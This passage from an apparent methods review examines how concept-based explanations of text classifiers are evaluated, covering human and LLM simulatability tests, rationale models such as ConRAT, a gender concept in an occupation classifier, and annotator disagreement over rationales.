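For the prediction test, Sun and colleagues recruited 24 people on Prolific and used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles from AG News. They chose these two datasets because people had found them the hardest to classify unaided. Participants first classified the texts without explanations. They then saw one method's explanations, predicted the classifier's outputs and rated their confidence.

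| Explanation | Accuracy, beer | Confidence, beer | Accuracy, news | Confidence, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

The rise from 80.8% to 96.7% is weaker evidence for COCKATIEL than it looks, because participants saw the explanation of the text whose label they had to predict, including how much each concept contributed to the choice between classes. They could have worked out the answer from the contributions without reading the review. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal give explanations only for the examples that people learn from.

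COCKATIEL's concepts can reveal the predicted label even without the contributions. An analyst explaining a single review has to use either the positive or the negative set of concepts, and would naturally choose the set for the label the model predicted. If Sun and colleagues did this, participants could predict the label just by learning which concepts belonged to which label, which is easy with a summary like "Positive sentiment phrases".

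The researchers chose texts on which each method was 80–90% accurate, so a classifier was wrong on only two to four of the 20. People who always gave the correct label would have predicted 80–90% of the outputs. With COCKATIEL's explanations, participants predicted the output correctly in 58 of 60 answers, so they must have predicted most of the classifier's errors too. If there were two errors, for example, at least four of the six answers about them were right. We would expect this result if people had learned how the classifier works, but also if they had read its output off the explanation.

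The baseline is also doubtful. Without explanations, people were asked to classify the texts, and the four methods share one baseline figure even though they don't all explain the same classifier. The 80.8% may therefore measure how often people gave the correct label rather than how often they predicted the classifier's output. If so, part of the rise comes from comparing answers to two different questions.

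This would affect the confidence ratings too, since people may be less sure of what a classifier will output than of their own opinion. Sun and colleagues interpret lower confidence as a sign that the other methods' explanations are confusing and reduce trust, but confidence also fell slightly with ECO-Concept's explanations on beer reviews and rose a little with COCKATIEL's on news articles.

Finally, the 60 answers per method may come from very few people. With three answers per question, four methods and two datasets, the test would need exactly 24 participants if each person judged all 20 texts in one condition. Only three people would then have seen COCKATIEL's explanations of beer reviews. COCKATIEL's accuracy also differs from ECO-Concept's by one answer. I don't think we can tell from this test whether COCKATIEL helps people predict a classifier.

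### A language model in place of the person

In ConSim, Poché and colleagues made the test cheaper by giving the person's task to a language model, which they call a user-LLM and later papers call a simulator. Its prompt describes the classification task, may include explanations and examples, and asks for the classifier's labels on new texts. The new texts never come with explanations. The researchers used five kinds of prompt:

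| Prompt | Important concepts for each class | Examples with the classifier's labels | Concepts in each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | No | No |
| Task and concepts | Yes | No | No |
| Task and examples | No | Yes | No |
| Task, concepts and examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two prompts without concepts are the baselines. Each prompt also has an anonymous version, in which a label such as "surgeon" becomes "Class_0".

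Each run uses 40 texts, 20 as examples and 20 as test questions. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40. The prompt describes most concepts with word lists and gives their importance as one of four signs from "−−" to "++". It leaves out concepts that account for less than 5% of the total importance. Unlike COCKATIEL, ConSim finds one set of concepts for all classes together, so an analyst doesn't need the predicted label to choose a set.

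The four datasets are short biographies of people in ten occupations, film reviews from IMDB, film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and tweets labelled by emotion. The classifiers are DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), Google's T5 and Llama 3 8B, which classifies through prompts without fine-tuning. DistilBERT and T5 also have versions with an added ReLU, and NMF can run only on those versions. Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator and tried more than 23,000 settings for about seven dollars.

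Scores are comparable only when everything except the method is the same, so the researchers compared each pair of methods in identical settings. They ranked each method by how many rivals it beat or tied in at least half of the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

| Rank | All settings | IMDB only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NMF | NMF |
| 2 | SAE and ICA (tied) | No explanation |
| 3 | – | ICA and raw neurons (tied) |
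| 4 | Raw neurons | – |
| 5 | No explanation | SAE |
| 6 | PCA | SVD |
| 7 | SVD | PCA |

"Raw neurons" treats each number in the activation as a concept. NMF also ranked first with two versions of Gemini 1.5 on a smaller set of experiments.

This supports COCKATIEL's choice of NMF, but ConSim didn't test the rest of COCKATIEL. ConSim ranked concepts by gradient times coefficient instead of the Sobol index, and described them with lists of words instead of highlighted sentences. The order of the methods also doesn't show how much any of them helped. A method could rank above its rival by winning 55% of their comparisons by one point or all of them by 20.

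Poché and colleagues themselves noticed a more serious problem. When the prompt contained the real class names, they found no difference between scores with and without explanations. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was solving the classification task and ignoring the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only when the class names were hidden. Adding the concepts for each example did not improve scores further.

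### How a simulator can bypass the explanation

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues followed up on this suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They repeated the tests on six datasets with four newer simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 50 random selections of texts instead of five, which makes small differences easier to detect. They also tested LIME explanations and free-text reasons written by a language model to see whether the problem was specific to concepts.

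With the class names visible, concepts generally raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 by only one to three points. Average scores were around 64–68%. LIME reliably helped only Qwen, and written reasons did not reliably help any of the three. Llama's scores fell with almost every kind of explanation.

Small gains could mean that the explanations contain little useful information, or that the simulator is classifying the texts itself. Several results suggest the second.

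Given only the task description and no information about the classifier, the simulators still scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the correct label would score 50%, so scoring 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Presumably the simulator and the classifier often make the same mistakes, either because a text is misleading or because the human label is wrong. Testing on errors therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for a simulator to score well by doing the task itself instead of predicting the classifier.

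The simulators also gave mostly the same answers whatever the prompt contained. Their predictions under any two kinds of prompt agreed 77–90% of the time on average, even when one prompt contained only the task description.

The clearest case is IMDB. With no examples in the prompt, every simulator gave the correct sentiment for more than 90% of the reviews but agreed with the classifier on only 45–53%, whatever the prompt. The simulators were judging the sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output, so they matched the classifier about as often as it was right. Instructing them to reproduce its output "even when you would otherwise disagree" didn't solve the problem, and generally lowered Qwen's scores across the datasets.

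Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, a dataset with easily confused labels such as anger, annoyance and neutral. This fits the same account, since a simulator that can't easily solve a task is more likely to use the explanations. Poché and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that the simulators ignore explanations altogether.

### Why hiding the class names isn't enough

ConSim hides the class names to prevent this, but concepts can reveal them. One concept in its example prompt has the words "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". If the prompt lists this concept as important for Class_6, the simulator can work out that Class_6 means attorney and go back to classifying the biographies itself.

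Poché and colleagues' empty explanation, which gives the class names as concepts, shows how large this effect can be. When the prompt already showed the names, it scored 0.2 points higher than no explanation, which could be chance. When the names were hidden, it scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the sparse autoencoder, the best real method.

Subtracting these figures gives the sparse autoencoder a gain of 11.6 points over no explanation when class names were hidden. Concepts gained only one to three points when the names were visible. Much of the difference probably comes from working out which class each hidden label stands for, but we can't determine how much from the score. Removing class names from the concepts wouldn't prevent this, because words like "courtroom" and "litigation" would also reveal the class.

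### Which of ConSim's conclusions survive

The methods kept roughly the same order when the original test was repeated. In the closest repetition, a sparse autoencoder came first, followed by ICA and Semi-NMF, and all three did better than no explanation. PCA and SVD were again near the bottom. Labelling concepts with word lists still worked better than using names written by a language model.

The new experiments could not test NMF's first-place ranking because their classifiers produce negative activations, which required using Semi-NMF instead. The differences between methods are also small, so even a reliable ranking may be of little use to someone choosing a method. When class names were visible, the sparse autoencoder beat each of the other methods in 60–66% of comparisons, but its average lead was only 1.3 to 1.8 points.

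The claim that explanations help a simulator predict the classifier is now weaker. The gains are small when the names are visible and may come from decoding when the names are hidden. The IMDB rankings are the least trustworthy because the simulators there mostly reported the reviews' sentiment.

Poché and colleagues recommend the following:

- Use more texts that the classifier gets wrong.
- Include an empty explanation that reveals the class names, so that decoding can't pass for understanding.
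- Report results for several simulators separately, and prefer more capable ones.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable scores, and report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't solve from what it already knows.

More capable simulators may not help as much as less capable ones. They may follow explanations better, but they are also better at classifying the texts without explanations. The largest simulator in these experiments had about 15 billion parameters, and none used step-by-step reasoning, so the balance between these two effects could be different for larger models.

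### Designing a better test

Hiding the class names of a film-review classifier achieves little by itself, because after a few examples anyone can tell that Class_0 means praise and can then judge the sentiment of each new review. Hiding the names is still worthwhile if every group, including the one without explanations, sees enough examples to work out what the classes mean, since participants then learn less about the classes from the explanations.

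The test also needs a control with shuffled explanations, which neither ConSim nor the 2026 paper includes. The simplest version pairs each example with the explanation of another example chosen at random. If people or simulators predict the model as well with shuffled explanations as with the real ones, the content of the explanations made no difference.

But random shuffling also breaks the connection between concepts and classes, so a real explanation could beat this control just by revealing the classifier's label. A stricter control swaps explanations only between examples that the classifier gave the same label. A positive prediction still comes with positive concepts, but from a different review. The table compares the information left in each condition.

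| Condition | Looks like an explanation | Reveals what the classes mean | Fits the particular example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | No | No | No |
| Shuffled across all examples | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Class names as concepts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shuffled within each predicted class | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only a gain over the last two controls would be good evidence that the specific concepts help. Each condition needs its own participants, because people can't forget the explanations they have already seen. All groups should read the examples the same number of times, so that practice affects them equally.

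Half of the test reviews should be ones that the classifier gets wrong. A small trial can identify errors that people predict without any information about the classifier, so that the main test can leave them out. Researchers should report separate scores for the reviews the classifier gets wrong and the reviews it gets right. If explanations merely make people suspicious, so that they reverse more of their answers, they will predict more of the errors but fewer of the correct outputs, and a single average could hide this.

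It would also help to test a classifier with a known fault. An analyst could train one on film reviews in which every review that mentions a particular streaming service is labelled negative, whatever the reviewer thought. People who go only by the sentiment will wrongly expect a positive label for a glowing review that names the service. If people shown COCKATIEL's concepts predict a negative label, and people shown shuffled concepts don't, the first group has learned something about the classifier that they couldn't have guessed without the explanations.

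## When agreement with people and influence on the model come apart

A concept can match what people say about a text without affecting the classifier's output, or the reverse. The table gives an invented example of each combination for a film-review classifier.

| Invented concept | Do people give it as a reason? | Does removing it change the output? | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
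| Praise of the acting | Yes | Yes | The classifier relies on something readers would accept |
| Remarks about the music | Yes | No | The activations contain the topic, but the head doesn't use it |
| Mentions of a festival screening | No | Yes | The classifier may have learned a shortcut, or a real regularity that people overlook |
| Mentions of the running time | No | No | The concept can wait, unless it matters for a few unusual reviews |

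A test of agreement alone gives the acting and music concepts the same good score, although an explanation that cited the music would be false. It also gives the festival and running-time concepts the same bad score, so an analyst who relied on it would discard the festival concept, which is the one most worth investigating. People who go to festivals may mostly review films they like, in which case the classifier would be right about most of their reviews but wrong when they hated the film.

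Li and colleagues compared measures of faithfulness (how much a concept influences the model) with measures of readability for their 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, and found correlations between 0.0 and 0.3. At 0.3, the more readable of two concepts is also the more influential one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% at 0.

Some of this is noise, since the faithfulness measures correlated with each other at only about 0.5 on average. Readability is also a weaker property than agreement, because a concept is readable if its strongest words belong together, whether or not anyone would give it as a reason. Still, a clear name is poor evidence that a concept matters to the model.

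### Accurate models that choose other passages

In a rationale model, the part that makes the prediction receives only the selected passage, so the prediction depends on that passage. Antognini and Faltings compared ConRAT with five other rationale models on Amazon reviews of electronics. Each model used a 30-word passage to predict whether the rating was high or low.

The researchers used reviews with "pros:" and "cons:" headings instead of having people mark the reviews by hand. They counted the first 50 tokens after "pros:" as the reason for a high rating and the first 50 after "cons:" as the reason for a low one. A 30-word passage can therefore reach an F1 of at most about 75. CAR, the only model in the table that wasn't in the beer comparison, looks for one passage that supports the label and another that counts against it.

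| Model | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 75.5% | 32.6% | 23.8 |
| ConRAT, one concept | 75.5% | 56.4% | 41.3 |
| Intro-3P | 75.2% | 22.1% | 16.2 |
| CAR | 73.6% | 33.0% | 24.2 |
| InvRAT | 71.5% | 44.3% | 32.4 |
| RNP-3P | 70.0% | 49.4% | 36.0 |

Excluding ConRAT, the two most accurate models had the lowest F1 and the least accurate had the highest. Intro-3P did no better than chance at finding the lists. The average review has 224 words, so 50 tokens are about 22% of it, and a random passage would have roughly the same precision as Intro-3P.

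Intro-3P may still have found good evidence. If a review ends with "I'd buy it again tomorrow", that sentence is strong evidence for a high rating, but it counts as a mistake here because it isn't in the list of pros. But the choice of passage may instead work as a code. Intro-3P's generator already has a prediction based on the whole review, and it could learn to pick passages that signal this prediction to the predictor.

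ConRAT's result shows that accuracy and agreement with people don't have to conflict. With one concept, it was as accurate as RNP and had the highest F1 in the table. But we can't predict one score from the other. Versions of ConRAT that started with two, four or six concepts and kept the two most dissimilar were all 75.3–75.4% accurate, while their F1 ranged from 24.6 to 36.6.

Antognini and Faltings also removed parts of ConRAT one at a time, this time on the beer reviews.

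| Version of ConRAT | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with five concepts | 89.64% | 26.90 |
| No penalty for overlapping passages | 91.05% | 18.37 |
| No penalty for similar representations | 90.85% | 16.95 |
| All concepts treated as present in every review | 89.74% | 21.42 |
| No teacher | 86.52% | 26.99 |

Without the overlap penalty, the model got about 70 more of the 5,000 test reviews right, but its agreement with the annotators fell by almost a third. Antognini and Faltings say spurious correlations certainly caused the gain in accuracy, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that the penalties restrict the model, so without them it can concentrate on whichever passages predict the rating best.

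F1 also falls partly because the test matches five concepts to five labels. If several concepts select the sentence with the reviewer's overall verdict, at most one of them can match its label well. Testing both versions on reviews whose overall rating differs from most of the aspect ratings could show whether the extra accuracy is spurious. If the gain came from correlations between aspects, it should shrink or disappear on those reviews.

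By contrast, removing the teacher lowered accuracy by 3 points and left agreement unchanged. So a change to a model can affect either score while barely affecting the other.

### Gender in a model that predicts occupations

To look for an influential concept that people wouldn't accept as a reason, Jourdan examined gender in a RoBERTa classifier that predicts which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography. Her method has four steps:

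1. Use SVD to split the activations before the last layer into 20 concepts.
2. Train a separate classifier to predict the person's gender from the same activations.
3. Compute the total Sobol index of each concept twice, once for occupation and once for gender.
4. Remove the concepts with the highest ratio of gender importance to occupation importance, then train a new head to predict occupation from what is left.

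The table shows three of the concepts, numbered in the order of removal.

| Concept | Content | Index for gender | Index for occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Words such as "she" and "his" | 32% | 5% |
| 8 | Professions with far more women than men, or the reverse | 16% | 12% |
| 19 | Professors | 12% | 33% |

Concept 1 is easy to name, but few people would accept "she" as a reason for calling someone a dietitian. It had little effect on occupation accuracy, though, so it isn't an example of an influential concept that people would reject. When Jourdan removed it, accuracy in predicting occupation only fell from 86.4% to 86.3%, while accuracy in predicting gender fell from 96% to 82.3%. The activations contained a lot of information about gender that the occupation task hardly needed. The index of 32% comes from the separate gender classifier, so it reflects what can be read from the activations,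 not how the occupation model uses them.

The original model may still have used the concept. Jourdan calls it irrelevant for occupation, but 5% is exactly what each of 20 equally important concepts would get if they didn't interact. Because she trained a new head, the 86.3% shows that a model can predict occupations without concept 1, but it doesn't show whether the original head used it. A change of 0.1 points can also hide larger changes that cancel out, such as more female surgeons classified correctly and more female nurses classified wrongly. Counting the changed labels separately for women and men in each occupation would reveal such changes.

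Concept 8 is a better candidate because it clearly influences the predicted occupation. Its biographies include those of dietitians (92.8% women), models (83%), chiropractors (26.8%) and software engineers (16.2%). But we can't determine from the two indices whether RoBERTa uses gender to help recognize dietitians, or whether the concept contains only information about the professions, from which the gender classifier infers gender. Jourdan also collected no human explanations, so we are only assuming that people would reject the concept as a reason.

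A more direct test would be to change "she" to "he" throughout a biography and leave the rest alone. If the predicted occupation changed, gender must have influenced it, but if it stayed the same, gender could still have an influence through other words. *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) reports that RoBERTa can still predict gender with over 90% accuracy after training on biographies without explicit gender words. A person who checked only the pronouns would miss the clues in the remaining words.

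For now, the AG News concept that responded to "AFP", the news agency's name, is probably a clearer case of influence without agreement.

### What a human explanation is evidence of

Researchers use several kinds of human explanation, and a concept can match one kind but not another. The table applies three of them to the earlier invented review: "The plot is thin and half the jokes are old, but the two leads are so warm together that I left smiling."

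| Kind | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect annotation | "The plot is thin", marked as plot | Where the review discusses a topic |
| Rationale | "so warm together that I left smiling", marked for the positive label | Which passage supports a label |
| Written explanation | "The reviewer forgives a weak script because of the cast." | A reason in the annotator's own words |

A concept for remarks about the plot should match the aspect annotation but not the rationale, because a thin plot is no reason to call a review positive. The beer test used aspect annotations, so it tested only whether concepts match aspects.

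The written explanation is harder to compare with a concept. Its main idea is that the reviewer forgives the script, but no word in the review expresses this, so a concept could capture the idea exactly and have no marked words to overlap with. A person or a language model would have to judge whether the concept's excerpts express the same reason, and that judgment can be wrong in the same ways as a concept name.

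People who agree on a reason may still mark different words for it. *LiTEx* (2025) describes a test with 201 examples that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Two annotators saw the correct label and a written explanation, and highlighted the words that supported it. The overlap between their highlights (shared words divided by all words that either person marked) was 0.89. Their overlap with the highlights in the original dataset was only 0.66 and 0.71, or F1 scores of about 79 and 83 out of 100. A program could therefore find the right reason in every example and still score well below 100 against the dataset's highlights.

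The instructions given to annotators also matter. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) notes that researchers usually give annotators the correct label and ask them to mark the words that support it. Annotators can do this even if they would have chosen another label, so the procedure hides some of their disagreement. The study instead let annotators choose their own labels before marking their reasons. For sentiment, it left out neutral texts because it isn't clear what would count as evidence that a text is neutral.

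### How much people disagree

The two beer experts had a kappa of 0.93 when they labelled topics. People agree much less when they mark reasons, at least in the following tasks, which may be harder than judging a film review.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports how closely people agreed on which words made social media posts offensive or hateful, measured by alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha for the marked words was 0.49 among three annotators per post in an English collection and 0.62 between two experts in a Portuguese one. For the labels, it was 0.42 in English and 0.75 in Portuguese, so agreeing on the words isn't always harder than agreeing on the label.

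*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) reports an average kappa of 0.36 between annotators on evidence about climate claims. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) found low agreement even between two legal experts, who marked the passages that supported the outcome of human rights cases for 76 pairs of cases and allegations.

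In the climate study, the macro-averaged F1 between two people was 57 on average. A concept that scored 57 against one of those annotators on the same measure would agree with that person about as well as another person does. If a report gives only the concept's score, readers may compare it with 100, even though people don't agree that closely with each other.

Annotators can also disagree for several reasons. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) studied emotion labels for 1,677 passages from *The Old Man and the Sea* and compared the patterns with those in two other datasets. Some annotators applied labels more broadly than others, and some drew the line between similar emotions differently. Missing answers could also look like disagreement. If annotators of film reviews differ mainly in how much text they mark, a concept can match the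 text they all marked. If they disagree about which passage counts, they have no marked text in common, and averaging their marks would produce an explanation that none of them gave.

People may find it easier to agree on what is present in a text than on what matters most. In *SeedBERT* (2022), annotators read transcripts of video clips and chose all the emotions present, then the main one. They agreed substantially less on the main emotion. For one clip, two people chose happiness, two chose anger and one chose disgust. The researchers hypothesize that the annotators attended to different parts of the text. If the same happens with reviews, people will agree that a review praises the acting and criticizes the plot, but not on which decided the verdict. There would then be no single human ranking to compare with a ranking of concepts by their influence on the model.

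Some disagreement comes from the measure itself. Kappa corrects for chance, which requires counting the passages that neither person marked. *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020) points out that this makes kappa impractical when people can mark passages of any length, because there are so many possible passages. If "trip" occurs four times in a story, two people can also mark different occurrences and mean the same thing, which a comparison of positions would count as disagreement. Researchers who compare concepts with rationales should therefore give credit for partial overlap and check whether an apparent miss is another mention of the same thing.

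### Experts' criteria instead of marked passages

Another way to measure agreement is to ask experts what counts as a good reason for a whole task, instead of having them mark every text. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) does this for seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, including predicting the emotion in a Reddit comment and predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

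A language model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task. Experts then removed, added and revised criteria until they were satisfied. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 increases the risk of rapid progression and death.

To score an explanation, another language model splits it into separate claims and discards those that have no basis in the input or don't help explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims under the criteria they relate to and decides whether each group matches its criterion completely (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). Each claim gets the score of its best match, and discarded or unmatched claims get 0. The final score is the average over all *n* claims:

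score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose an explanation makes four claims. One matches a criterion completely, one matches partially, one is invented, and one is true but irrelevant. The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375. If the explanation made only the first claim, it would score 1. The measure therefore works like precision, in that bad reasons lower the score but missing ones do not.

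Havaldar and colleagues scored explanations by six language models under four kinds of prompt. Average scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 for emotion and from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. Higher-scoring explanations didn't consistently come with more accurate predictions, so a model can answer correctly while giving reasons that experts consider irrelevant, or give the experts' reasons and still answer incorrectly.

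The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. This may mean the drafts were good, or that people tend to accept a reasonable list. Each field had only a few experts, although users can replace the criteria with their own.

T-FIX measures agreement with people but not influence on the model. A language model trained on medical textbooks can produce the right criteria for sepsis after reaching its answer in some other way. T-FIX also scores written explanations rather than concepts found in activations. But an analyst could adapt the idea by checking each named concept of an emotion classifier against the criteria for emotion. This would avoid the problem of marking exact words and could include reasons that don't appear in the text. The analyst would still have to measure each concept's influence separately.

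### Should we reward agreement?

Agreement is useful as a test of readability. People can't use an explanation they don't understand, and comparing concepts with existing marks takes less work than asking people to interpret each one. An agreement score ignores influence, but that doesn't matter for this purpose as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of faithfulness.

Agreement may also be evidence of the model's competence. If people's reasons for a judgment are good, a model that uses them is more likely to handle new kinds of text than one that relies on festival screenings. Havaldar and colleagues argue that reasoning that experts can't verify is a safety concern in high-stakes settings, even when the answer is correct. But this argument only works for concepts that influence the output. The music concept matches what people say about music, but that match doesn't show how well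 the head uses the concept. The argument also assumes that people know the right reasons. Where they don't, a model that uses better reasons will get a lower agreement score.

The objection to rewarding agreement is that it favours explanations that please readers. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, warn that convincing explanations of language models can miss what the models actually do, which can damage trust and safety in fields such as medicine and law.

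Choosing an NMF factorization by its agreement with people can hide what the classifier relies on. Suppose two factorizations rebuild the activations equally well, but one has a separate concept for festival screenings, while the other spreads that information over "praise of the acting" and "praise of the story". The second will probably agree better with human marks. An analyst who picks it for that reason gets a more attractive explanation but loses the concept that would have exposed the classifier's reliance on festival screenings. Trying several layers, seeds and numbers of concepts and keeping the set that looks most sensible has the same effect, even if no one intends it.

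The objection is weaker for models with built-in concepts. When ConRAT's penalties make its passages more distinct, they change the predictor's input, so both the model and the explanation change. Rewarding agreement with people can then be reasonable, though it may reduce accuracy. It still doesn't guarantee that the predictor uses a passage the way people would, since a model could select exactly the sentence about the acting but base its prediction on the exclamation mark at the end.

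For a classifier that already exists, it is safer to leave agreement with people out of the choice of concepts. The analyst can choose the settings by how well they preserve the model's outputs and how stable the concepts are, rank the concepts by influence, and only then compare the top ones with human explanations. Concepts that match no human explanation should stay in the published list. Jourdan plans to rank methods by both human understanding and fidelity to the model. The two scores should remain separate, because in a combined score, high human understanding could offset low fidelity.

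Reporting agreement separately for texts the classifier gets right and texts it gets wrong would also help. Suppose it labels a positive review negative because of one sarcastic joke. People asked to justify the correct label will mark the praise, while a faithful explanation should point to the joke, so agreement should be lower for such errors. If a method's explanations match people's just as well when the classifier is wrong, they may reflect what the review says rather than what the classifier used.
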